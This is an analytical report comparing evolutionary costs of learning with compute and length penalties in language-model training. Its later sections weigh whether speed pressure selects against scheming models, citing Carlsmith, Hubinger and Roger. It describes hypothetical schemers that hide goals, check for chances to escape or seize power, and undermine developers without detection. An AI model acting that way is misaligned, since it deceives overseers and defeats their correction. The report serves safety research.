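*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated a case in which learning made selection far more efficient. Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections. Only one arrangement is useful, and an organism that gets 19 connections right does no better than one that gets none right. Without learning, selection can't favor any organism over another until one has the whole arrangement by chance, out of 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities.

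The simulation works as follows:

1. Each of 20 genes has one of three variants. A 1 sets its connection correctly, a 0 sets it incorrectly, and a question mark leaves a switch for the organism to set during its life. At the start, about a quarter of the genes are 1s, a quarter are 0s and half are question marks.
2. Each of 1,000 organisms makes up to 1,000 learning trials. In every trial, it sets all its switches at random. If it finds the useful arrangement, it recognizes it and stops.
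3. An organism that succeeds on trial i gets a fitness of 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000. One that never succeeds gets 1, and one born with all 20 connections correct gets 20.
4. Organisms with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes but not the switch settings that their parents learned.

A single 0 makes success impossible. In the first generation, the chance of having none is 0.75²⁰, so only about three of the 1,000 organisms can learn the arrangement at all. The rest of the process depends on how much learning is left to do. For organisms without any 0s, the formula gives these averages:

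| Question marks | Average trials needed | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 512 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

Learning lets selection favor organisms that have only part of the correct gene arrangement, when otherwise only the complete arrangement would raise fitness. An organism with 10 correct genes and 10 left open to learning does much better than one that cannot learn the arrangement, and fixing one more of the open genes at its correct value raises expected fitness by almost half.

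In Houghton's (2024) restatement, *Cooperation as well as learning*, the 0s disappear by about generation 20. Evolution without learning never solved the problem. Twenty generations amount to 20,000 organisms, far fewer than a million, but these organisms could make up to 20 million learning trials, so the total number of attempts may be larger than in a blind search. Learning still saves time and energy because it replaces most of the births and deaths with trials, and Hinton and Nowlan point out that a trial takes much less of both than producing a whole organism.

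The simulation is an extreme case because partly correct networks have no value. If they had some, selection could improve them without learning, and learning would make less difference. The organisms must also recognize the useful arrangement when they find it, an ability that has to evolve first. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that the effect matters only if partly correct solutions in nature often add no fitness, which they couldn't establish.

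### How a learning cost moves skills into the genome

Time spent on failed trials is a learning cost because it lowers an organism's fitness score. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, says this cost is why correct genes replace question marks. But about 45% of the genes are still question marks after the 0s have disappeared, and Houghton reports no change after that.

Hinton and Nowlan explain that learning sets the last few switches in so few trials that there is little selection pressure to remove their question marks. Going from one question mark to none raises fitness by only 0.2%. This can't be the whole explanation, because 45% of the 20 genes is nine, and an organism with nine question marks has a fitness more than 40% below the maximum. Mayley follows the researcher Inman Harvey in attributing the remaining question marks to chance changes in the population. The simulation has no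 mutation, so if the 1 at some position disappears from the population by chance, it cannot come back.

Mayley tested the effect of a learning cost in a simpler simulation of 100 animals. Each animal has 20 genes, each either 0 or 1, and each gene determines one trait. An animal's fitness is its number of correct traits, and it can correct one trait by learning during its life. Offspring differ from their parent by at most one mutation. Mayley ran the 100-generation simulation 20 times without a learning cost and 20 times with a cost of 0.5 for each animal that used learning.

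Without a penalty for learning, an animal born with 19 correct traits learns the last one and scores 20, the same as an animal born with all 20. Selection therefore favors neither, and only about 15% of the population ended up with all the traits in their genes, about as many as Mayley calculated mutation would produce anyway. With the penalty, the learner scores 19.5, which is better than staying at 19 but worse than being born with the trait. About 90% of the population then had all 20 traits in their genes, and most of the rest were new mutants.

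The population took longer to reach the best score when learning carried a penalty, but it was still faster than a population that couldn't learn. Learning therefore helped selection find the skill, and the penalty caused the skill to become genetically encoded.

This happens only if the score includes performance during learning, as Grimmer's does by adding up performance at every step. Mayley points out that if the score covers only performance after learning, a slow learner scores as well as an animal born with the skill.

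A small change in behavior must also require only a small change in the genes. Mayley showed this by scrambling the relation between genes and traits, so that changing one gene reversed 19 of the 20 traits. Animals could learn a single trait as easily as before, but to be born with it they would have needed almost completely different genes. The population never reached the best score, and its members kept learning, with the fitness penalty that carried.

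Some skills could not move into the genome even if learning them had a high cost and the relation between genes and behavior were favorable. Mayley's example is the English language, which would be very hard to specify genetically even if it never changed. Knowledge of changing surroundings, such as where to find food, also has to be learned, so animals continue to bear the cost of learning it.

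## Whether AI training charges a model for the compute it uses

When a hungry fly forms a long-term memory, it uses energy it may need to survive. Pretraining imposes no comparable penalty on a language model, because the model's design determines how much computation it does for each token. Developers can add a penalty later in training by lowering the reward when the model writes long reasoning.

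### Fixed work per token

In a standard transformer, every token passes through every layer, and each layer performs the same multiplications whatever its weights are. Multiplying by zero normally takes as much computation as multiplying by any other number. The text determines how many tokens the network reads. Because the loss measures only prediction error, two sets of weights that predict equally well have the same loss, even if one carries out an elaborate procedure and the other barely uses half its layers.

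A model's design does cap the number of consecutive steps it can take per token. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate this cap for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The model has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in order, so it can take about 500 serial steps per token, with billions of operations running in parallel within them. A procedure that needs 600 serial steps doesn't fit, but procedures of 50 and 450 steps both do, and neither has an advantage if they predict equally well.

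Under a cap, pretraining still discourages wasted computation, but only where the waste displaces useful computation. Suppose that predicting a difficult token well takes all 500 steps the cap allows. A network that uses ten of them on something irrelevant has 490 left, and its prediction gets worse. If a good prediction takes only 300 steps, the ten wasted steps do no harm. Similarly, for the network's width, a useless circuit matters only if it occupies weights that could improve the predictions.

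Some designs are exceptions because they let a network repeat its layers a variable number of times. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 forum post, points out that a standard gradient cannot adjust the number of repetitions, because that number changes in whole steps and has no slope to follow. Developers can get around this by having the network output a probability of stopping after each repetition. They can then subtract a little from the score for every expected repetition, which would penalize the network directly for the compute it uses. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that none of the published ways around the limit on serial steps had caught on in open models by December 2024.

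Training doesn't usually penalize a model for the compute it uses, even if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 552 billion parameters in its main network. It uses 8 billion of them per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. Training influences which parameters the model uses for a token, but the designers decided how many.

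### Putting a price on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each written token takes another pass through the network, so the weights now affect how much compute the model uses by determining when it stops. Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically penalize compute use. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) observes that the standard reward typically depends on the outcome. Under such a reward, a correct answer gets the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 50.

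Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, changed the reward to include a price. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

1 − α × σ((L − m)/s).

L is the answer's length in tokens, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.2, m is 4,000 and s is 1,000, a correct answer earns about 0.95 at 3,000 tokens, 0.90 at 4,000 and 0.85 at 5,000. A correct answer earns at least 0.8 however long it is, so the model never gains by giving up accuracy on a problem to be brief.

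During training, the model writes eight answers to each problem. The formula compares answers only with others to the same problem, so a hard problem that needs long reasoning doesn't lead to a larger penalty than an easy one. The penalty is also relative. If all the answers become 500 tokens shorter, the longest ones are still at a disadvantage because the average falls by the same amount. Relative fitness works the same way in the replicator equation, where an animal's success depends on how it compares with the rest of the population.

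After 100 steps of reinforcement learning with α at 0.1, a model with 7 billion parameters cut its token use from about 4,000 to 2,800 on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, and lost 1% in accuracy. The savings were largest on problems that least needed long reasoning. With α at 0.2, the model used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems than it did after the same training without a penalty, but only 22% fewer on problems from AIME, a difficult competition. When Arora and Zanette raised α to 0.4, the answers became shorter so quickly that accuracy fell more.

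A cap on length doesn't favor the shorter of two correct answers if both are within the limit, whereas a penalty that grows with length does. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave zero reward to any answer over a limit, such as 4,000 tokens, and no penalty to answers within it. After they fixed several problems in the training procedure, the model's answers became over 70% shorter without losing accuracy. The length fell quickly at first, then grew until the model was making full use of the limit.

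A cap can keep length well below the limit. An earlier version of the procedure settled at about 2,000 tokens, half of what the cap allowed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to easy problems, which came to dominate training and led the model to be brief on harder ones too.

Developers can also penalize only the tokens beyond a set allowance. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, gives a successful attempt the full reward of 1 if it uses at most N tokens. A longer successful attempt, with n tokens, earns 1 − α ln(n/N). With α at 0.1, each doubling of n beyond N lowers the reward by about 0.07. The penalty applies only to successful attempts, so the agent loses no additional reward when a long exploration fails.

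DeepSeek uses a price in a commercial model. During reinforcement learning, the prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and training subtracts

k(b) × (number of reasoning tokens)/(reference length)

from the reward, up to a maximum. The factor k(b) shrinks exponentially as b rises, so tokens are cheaper at higher effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* works out how long the model should reason under this rule. It should continue until one more token raises the chance of solving the problem by exactly as much as the token takes off the reward. If 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.01, another 1,000 are worthwhile as long as they raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point. Once the total penalty reaches its maximum, further tokens are free.

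Customers can choose effort levels of 50, 75 or 100. The model's weights are fixed by then, so nothing penalizes it for a long answer. The stated level only brings out habits that the model formed when training penalized it for using tokens.

### How much accuracy the price costs

The results depend heavily on problem difficulty. Raising the DeepSeek model's effort level from 25 to 100 increased its average response on the very hard problems of MathArena Apex from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens, and its accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, raising the effort level added only 1.3 percentage points to its accuracy.

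Much long reasoning on easier problems seems to be wasted. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), training with a length penalty raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six tests from 42.3% to 46.5% and cut its average length from 9,988 tokens to 4,367. The same kind of training without the penalty reached 45.7% with 6,613 tokens, so the penalty itself saved about a third of the tokens and added less than a percentage point of accuracy.

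Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different kinds and strengths. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. For example, one model solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems using about 6,600 tokens per answer when trained with a penalty, and 19.5% using more than 12,000 tokens when trained without one. Another model did at least as well without a penalty as with the best penalty.

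Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem to find out why longer reasoning could do worse. As reasoning got longer, the most common answer was right more often, but individual answers varied more. So even where average accuracy fell, longer reasoning would help someone who ran the model many times and took the most common answer.

All these penalties are based on the number of tokens. They don't apply to computation within a single pass through the network, which is still limited only by the cap on steps. A model can reduce its penalty by doing more within each pass and writing fewer tokens, if it has unused steps.

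### Costs that developers bear

Developers pay for every token a model processes, which gives them a reason to build models that take little compute to run. Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters performs as well after training on 2 trillion tokens as a model with 50 billion parameters does after training on 8 trillion. By the 6ND estimate, training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations for the larger model and twice as many for the smaller one. But the smaller model uses 10¹¹ fewer operations on each token it processes after training, so its total compute is lower once it has processed more than 12 trillion tokens in use.

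Current models fit this reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model from the company Reflection that uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 per active parameter, and reports that the model needs a third to a quarter of the inference compute of many comparable models. DeepSeek's model trained on 45 trillion tokens, or about 2,800 for each parameter it uses when generating text. Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 per parameter. These ratios exaggerate the difference, because inactive parameters also store what a model has learned. Still, DeepSeek says its design aims to lower the cost of serving users.

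Running a model costs the developer money, so a design that needs too much compute loses money or never gets built. During training, the network the developers chose limits how much compute the model can use. Gradient descent works within that network and never compares it with a smaller one.

The training budget creates a similar pressure. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* points out that if a network makes more passes per attempt at a task, the same budget allows fewer attempts. The post suggests starting with few passes and adding more only until the network performs well. The developers would then be selecting for networks that solve the task quickly, which a gradient cannot do.

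Training also has to end, which favors solutions that gradient descent finds early. A solution that takes ten times as many updates may never appear, even if it would predict better. Other solutions may be unreachable however long training runs. Hubinger and colleagues note that a process of small improvements can miss an excellent algorithm if all the nearby ones perform badly.

A solution that is quick to learn may be slow to run, though. Suppose a network has to simulate bouncing balls in a box. Checking every pair of balls for a collision is a simple rule, and simple rules are often easy to find, but 1,000 balls make almost 500,000 pairs. Checking only neighboring balls is much faster, although the network has to learn which balls are neighbors. *Musings on the Speed Prior* uses a similar example to show a danger of rewarding speed. If balls in the training data only hit their neighbors,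 a preference for fast programs favors checking only neighbors, which fails once balls from different parts of the box mix.

### The speed argument about hidden goals

AI safety researchers also call a deceptively aligned model a schemer. According to the speed argument, a preference for less computation tends to select against schemers, because a schemer has to solve the task and also work out that doing so serves its hidden goal.

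Hubinger and colleagues made a cautious version of this argument in 2019. If a model has a fixed amount of computation, a deceptive model that looks for chances to pursue its own goal has less left for the task, and its plans may be worse. An explicit or implicit penalty on time would then favor a model that has adopted the intended goal. But they said it was unclear how much extra computation deception would take. On a complex task, it might be very little compared with the task itself. Gradient descent might also get stuck with a deceptive model if no series of small improvements leads away from it.

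The philosopher Joe Carlsmith attempted a figure in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He distinguished three kinds of extra reasoning:

- deciding to do well in training for the sake of a later goal;
- checking whether the time has come to escape or seize power;
- undermining the developers in the meantime without getting caught, which a schemer can choose not to do.

His estimate covers only the first. He imagined a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, and assumed that the decision takes at least ten steps, during which the network does no work on the task. Ten steps is about 0.1% of the available computation.

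Carlsmith compared this with a possible advantage of scheming, which is that a schemer can have almost any goal, including one that is very simple to represent. He assumed that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a large model's parameters, so a simpler goal would save no more than 0.0001% of them. He concluded that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but called the calculation "very initial and hazy". The two percentages measure different things, so we can't learn much by comparing them unless we know how training trades steps against parameters.

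For a model with 500 steps per token, ten steps would be 2% instead of 0.1%. Either figure matters only if the task needs those steps. Carlsmith also mentions that a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, or remember the decision instead of repeating it for every token. *Musings on the Speed Prior* makes the same point about memory, since the network would then only have to look up a stored conclusion. Carlsmith suggests that once a stored conclusion such as "do well in training" produces good behavior by itself, gradient descent might keep it and remove the hidden goal that led to it.

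The other kinds of reasoning could take much more work. Carlsmith compares a schemer under close monitoring to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police regularly set traps. A murderer has to invent an alibi and keep it consistent, while an innocent suspect only has to remember where he was. Such reasoning might still take little work for a model much cleverer than its overseers.

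The answer depends on slack, Carlsmith's term for how much inefficiency training leaves in place. A difference of 0.1% affects the outcome only if training optimizes strongly enough to select on it. Larger influences could easily outweigh it, such as how long a model's written reasoning can be or how early the developers stop training.

### Slack in reasoning models

A model has far more room for extra computation when it reasons in writing. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a 2025 forum post, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger doubts that pressure to reason quickly matters for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, because they can reason for many serial steps and have enough slack to think about taking over. He proposes an experiment on a model that initially begins its reasoning with a short passage of scheming. He gives a 75%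 chance that as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero had would fail to remove the passage, even with a mild length penalty.

Arora and Zanette's formula shows why he may be right. Suppose α is 0.1, the standard deviation of answer lengths is 1,000 tokens, and the passage is 100 tokens long. Adding the passage to an answer of average length lowers the reward by about 0.0025. Getting the answer wrong lowers it by about 0.95, nearly 400 times as much, so chance differences in correctness can easily hide the effect of the passage.

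If all eight answers to a problem contain the passage, it has no effect, because it adds 100 tokens to the average length as well as to each answer. DeepSeek's method also compares each reward with the average for its group, so a penalty that all the answers share cancels out. Selection among animals likewise cannot act on a trait that every animal shares. But some answers will contain a slightly shorter version of the passage, so training could gradually shorten it. Roger's experiment would show whether this happens fast enough to matter.

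Roger was still less worried about scheming than before, but for other reasons. One of them involves speed indirectly. A reasoning model uses the same weights for short and long reasoning. Short reasoning leaves little room for scheming, and he expects the habits a model forms there to carry over to long reasoning. He also thinks that reinforcement learning adds little information compared with pretraining, so a model's reasoning stays close to the mostly harmless human reasoning it learned from. His estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AIs that could speed up safety research tenfold fell from about 25% to about 15%.

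A commenter disputed part of Roger's evidence, pointing to an OpenAI model that reasons at great length about how its graders will score it. Roger replied that those examples came from tests with prompts that point toward scheming, and that he had meant ordinary training. The commenter thought DeepSeek-R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden goals to protect. If so, its good behavior isn't evidence that pressure to use less computation prevents scheming, since the model would have had no reason to scheme anyway.

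Developers could penalize computation more heavily, but Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword". It may make models that do their own searching less likely to emerge, but if one emerges anyway, the penalty favors goals that are quick to evaluate. Working out what the developers want may take a lot of computation, so a model under time pressure could end up with a rough substitute that matches their wishes in training but not elsewhere.

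## Which biological costs correspond to training compute and which to inference compute

Animals are a precedent for a time penalty on models only if some biological cost resembles that penalty. To check this, we have to match each biological cost with training, inference or research compute. The matches depend on what we think training corresponds to, and people often make them without noticing this.

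In February 2026, when an interviewer asked about the electricity AI uses, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman replied that training a human takes a lot of energy too (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He counted 20 years of food as part of that training, plus the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought a fair comparison would cover only the energy that a person and a trained model each use to answer a question.

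Altman's count combines food and evolution, which most views put in different categories. If gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, the food corresponds to inference compute. If gradient descent corresponds to lifetime learning, evolution is more like the research that precedes a training run. Both count as training only if training corresponds to both natural selection and lifetime learning.

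Cotra's forecast treated the compute of evolution and the compute of one lifetime as alternative estimates of training compute. According to Epoch AI, it gave 10% weight to evolution and 5% to one lifetime. Another 65% went to methods that took only the brain's operations per second from biology, to guide their estimates of how much compute a model needs to run. These methods then derived training compute from neural network results.

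### Matching the costs

Training compute changes a model's weights. Its biological counterpart is therefore whatever changes the part of the animal that a view pairs with the weights. That part is the genome if gradient descent is like selection, and the brain's synapses if it is like lifetime learning. This rule gives the following matches:

| Biological cost | Gradient descent as natural selection | Gradient descent as lifetime learning | Training as something in between |
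|---|---|---|---|
| Energy to run the brain | Inference | Inference | Inference |
| Delay before acting | Inference | Inference | Inference |
| Learning during life | Inference | Training | Part training, part inference |
| Selection | Training | Research | Part training, part research |

Only some of these entries come from published arguments. Byrnes pairs lifetime learning with training in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, and the split entry for learning follows from Amodei's spectrum. Byrnes also puts engineers in evolution's place, but matching the deaths that selection requires with the compute that engineers use for experiments goes beyond his argument. The entries for energy and delay are also this report's own inferences, although Cotra's use of the brain's operations per second is consistent with them. If training matches neither evolution nor lifetime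 learning, only the running costs have counterparts.

The entries for energy and delay are right for a single thought, but not for all the energy a brain uses. Training a model includes running it, since 2N of the 6N operations per training token are a forward pass. A child's brain also has to run in order to learn, so if her learning counts as training, some of the energy that runs her brain does too.

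The split entry for learning means that the same lesson can use either kind of compute. Take a model with 10¹¹ parameters, arranged in 80 layers that are each 10,240 numbers wide, and suppose it has to learn from a million tokens of technical manuals. Training on them in short passages takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, after which each new token takes the usual 2 × 10¹¹. The model could also keep the manuals in its context. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) puts the compute per token at about

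2N + 2 × layers × width × tokens in the context.

By this formula, reading the manuals takes about 10¹⁸ operations, and every token the model writes afterward takes 1.8 × 10¹², or nine times the usual number. The calculation leaves out how much the model learns, and it may well learn less from one pass of gradient descent than from having the manuals in its context. But the result fits Amodei's remark to Patel that inference is the only obstacle to longer contexts.

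The match between selection and research compute is the loosest. Denain and Wu point out that a company can learn what worked for the leading developers and reproduce it for a fraction of what they spent. MiniMax's relatively large share of spending on final runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not. Animal species, by contrast, can rarely copy a gene from another species and so avoid the deaths involved in selecting for it themselves.

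### Animals have no separate deployment

Developers usually train a model, fix its weights and then put it to use. Nothing in an animal's life corresponds to that division.

If gradient descent corresponds to selection, an animal's genome is tested while the animal uses the brain that genome built. The energy the brain consumes affects how many offspring the animal leaves, and so affects the genes of the next generation. A popular model, by contrast, does most of its running after training, when the compute it uses can no longer affect the weights. To reproduce the animal's situation, developers would have to score each change to the weights partly by how much compute the changed model would need in use.

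If gradient descent corresponds to lifetime learning, a single brain has no division like the one between training and inference. Byrnes observes that a person works out something new in the same way whether she is studying economics or solving a problem for a client. A model works out new things through gradient descent during training, but in its activations during use.

### A model and a brain over a lifetime

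A model with 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹³ training tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Running it takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so inference compute equals training compute after 3 × 10¹³ tokens. Google announced in October 2025 that its AI products process 1.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens a month, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. At that rate, 3 × 10¹³ tokens take about 17 hours, although Google spreads its tokens over many models. After 10¹⁵ tokens, training would make up 3% of the example model's total compute.

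Counting research compute changes the proportions again. According to press reports used by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If final training runs took a tenth of the R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, 6% of the spending went to final runs, 54% to research and 40% to inference.

For the brain, suppose that an adult's uses 320 kilocalories a day. Kuzawa and colleagues found that a child's uses about twice as much at its peak, so 450 is a reasonable guess for the average over the first 20 years. Growing up then takes 3.3 million kilocalories, and 40 years of adult life take 4.7 million. The adult total overtakes the earlier one after 28 years, at age 48. The share that counts as training depends on the view and on where one draws the line:

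| Way of counting the brain's energy | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent is like selection, so all of life is inference | 0% | 100% |
| Gradient descent is like lifetime learning, and everything before age 20 is training | 41% | 59% |
| Gradient descent is like lifetime learning, and only what a growing brain uses beyond an adult's is training | 12% | 88% |

Counting by age includes the energy a child uses to see and walk, while counting only the extra energy leaves out adult learning. So even people who agree that lifetime learning is training can disagree by a factor of three or more about how much energy it takes.

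Training the model would take about 1,500 times as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years. On chips that each perform 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and draw 1,000 watts, including cooling, training would use 5.6 million kilowatt-hours, compared with 3,800 for the brain. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, likewise put the brain's energy advantage in lifelong learning at orders of magnitude.

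But a developer can train a model once and run any number of copies, whereas every person has to grow up. The 3 × 10¹³ tokens at which inference matches training are roughly what 100,000 people would say in 40 years if each spoke 15,000 words a day. Divided among those people, the energy used for training is about 55 kilowatt-hours each, much less than a childhood takes.

Altman's preferred comparison, of the energy used per answer, also depends on what one counts. In June 2025, before the release of GPT-5, he said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. An adult brain uses that much in about 80 seconds, but little of it goes to concentrating. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who concluded that demanding tasks take only 5% more energy than rest. If only this extra energy counts,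 0.34 watt-hours is enough for 26 minutes of hard thinking. Altman said that AI has probably caught up with people in energy efficiency, which is plausible if one counts all the energy the brain uses, but much less so if one counts only the extra.

### Three tests for whether a pressure transfers

Matching two costs gives them the same label, but it doesn't mean that they have the same effect. A biological cost can tell us what training will do to a model only if its counterpart meets three conditions:

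1. The cost counts in the outer objective, meaning the score that the outer process improves. For selection this is the number of surviving offspring, and for pretraining it is the prediction error.
2. The cost is a price and not a cap, so that using less always improves the score.
3. The cost falls on the thing being selected. If one mouse's hungry brain took food equally from every mouse in the field, its genes would be at no disadvantage.

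Here is how ordinary pretraining does, taking in-context learning as the model's counterpart to learning during life:

| Cost | Counts in the score? | Price or cap? | Falls on the weights being selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | Cap | No, on the developer |
| Delay | No | Cap | No, on the user |
| Learning: mistakes | Yes | Price | Yes |
| Learning: computation | No | Cap | No, on the developer |
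| Selection | No | Cap | No, on the developer |

**Energy** meets all three conditions in animals, because an animal whose brain uses more energy has to find more food. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* suggests that this pressure has favored neurons with branches arranged to save energy. Neurons also signal less than they could. According to Quanta Magazine, they could send distinguishable messages at up to 250 impulses per second but average about four. When an impulse reaches a synapse, it triggers the release of a chemical signal only about 20% of the time. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey explains that evolution maximized the information sent per unit of energy rather than total information. By that measure, the best rate is below ten impulses per second.

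Together with Jamadar's 5%, this suggests that a brain's energy use depends mainly on its size and construction, and much less on any particular thought. The closest counterpart in AI is therefore the developers' choice of a model's size. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that a developer who expects a model to process 10¹³ tokens in use can match a standard model of 30 billion parameters with one of 13.6 billion, trained on 2.84 times as much data, and save 28% of the total compute. This choice meets all three conditions, but it selects only a design, and gradient descent then selects among weights that all take the same compute to run. Length penalties in reinforcement learning do penalize weights for the compute they use, but only through the number of tokens the model writes.

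**Delay** meets the conditions for a mouse in the open with a hawk overhead, but barely meets them for a mouse in its burrow. In a model, delay depends heavily on the number of layers. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) finds that wider, shallower models answer sooner, and that extra width doesn't slow down smaller models. Developers can therefore reduce delay without reducing a model's size. Gradient descent can't reduce delay, because developers fix the number of layers before it starts, and the next word of a training text stays the same however long the model takes to predict it.

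**Learning** meets the conditions in insects that lay fewer eggs or die sooner because they learn. If in-context learning is the counterpart, pretraining reproduces part of this, because the score includes the mistakes a model makes while it learns from a text. The score leaves out the computation used to learn, whereas both count against an animal.

If the counterpart is gradient descent itself, the pressure to learn with less compute acts instead on the training code, which Byrnes pairs with the genome. Gradient descent reduces the error on the current sample and never compares a fast learner with a slow one. Developers make that comparison when they choose an architecture or training method that reaches a low error with less compute.

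The deaths that selection requires don't favor a mind that computes less, even among animals, because a variant gains no advantage from causing fewer deaths as it spreads. The counterpart in AI is a limited budget for updates or experiments, which doesn't favor such a mind either. Unlike selection, developers can deliberately design experiments that use fewer resources.

### What animal evidence adds to the speed argument

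*Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that, to the extent that people are well-intentioned and good at generalizing, we should like the kind of pressure that shaped their brains, and that this pressure appears to have favored speed.

This evidence is most relevant if gradient descent corresponds to selection, because selection penalized the energy used to run a brain. But any particular plan uses very little energy. If plotting raises the brain's energy use 5% above rest, an hour of it a day would take less than one extra kilocalorie. The time and attention it takes are probably a greater burden, since someone who is plotting can't do much else. People still deceive each other when it benefits them, so these burdens don't eliminate hidden aims. People also don't provide a direct test of deceptive alignment, since none of our early ancestors was hiding anything from natural selection.

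A penalty on the outer process may also fail to carry over to the inner one. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* calls this the problem of forwarding. A time penalty might favor a model that searches for its own methods, and a fast search tends to find methods that are simple to specify, which may not be the fastest to run. Animals may have a partial solution. Padamsey thinks mental fatigue evolved to limit energy use, because a brain that uses 5% more energy each day for 20 days uses an extra full day's worth. If so, selection has built a penalty on effort into how people choose what to do, which affects what they practice and learn.

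If gradient descent corresponds to lifetime learning, fatigue would be the most useful evidence. The closest counterpart to fatigue is a length penalty, which also discourages effort while the learner is still changing. *Musings on the Speed Prior* instead bases its argument on the brain's hardware, which combines a lot of memory with slow serial computation. A transformer is already similar, with a huge number of weights and a limited number of steps per token. If such hardware were enough to produce good behavior, models would already benefit from it, and there would be no reason to add a penalty.

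The same post suggests that saving energy and saving time usually go together, but neurons are an exception. They save energy by signaling slowly, which makes each step of a thought take longer. An energy penalty on a model might similarly favor slow, energy-efficient computation over the fast computation that the speed argument depends on.

If training lies between selection and lifetime learning, the animal evidence applies to only some phases of training. Pretraining would do part of what selection does, but without selection's penalty on the energy used to run the brain. Reinforcement learning with a length penalty would do part of what lifetime learning does, with a penalty on effort. Nobody knows how the work is divided between these two phases, so we can't use the evidence to predict how large the effect of a penalty would be.

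A skeptic can argue that evidence from animals adds nothing under any of these views. If training doesn't penalize a model's computation, the effect of such a penalty on animals is irrelevant. If it does, researchers can vary the penalty and observe the models, as in Roger's proposed experiment, and the results would outweigh any inference from brains. Evidence from animals also can't isolate the penalty's effect. Both posts on the speed prior acknowledge that human values may come more from other information in the genome, or from culture, than from any preference for speed. No species has reached human intelligence without having to supply its brain with energy, so there is nothing to compare people with.

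The skeptic seems right that we cannot learn from brains whether penalizing computation makes a model honest. Brains are better evidence that a learner can still be very capable under such a penalty, but reasoning models trained with length penalties show that more directly.

Animal biology can still suggest experiments. Starving flies stop forming one kind of long-term memory but keep the ability to form it. A length penalty might likewise make scheming rare in training without removing the ability, so that scheming returns when the model has less reason to limit its computation. Researchers could test this by training a model under a strong penalty until it stops scheming, then running it at its highest effort level.
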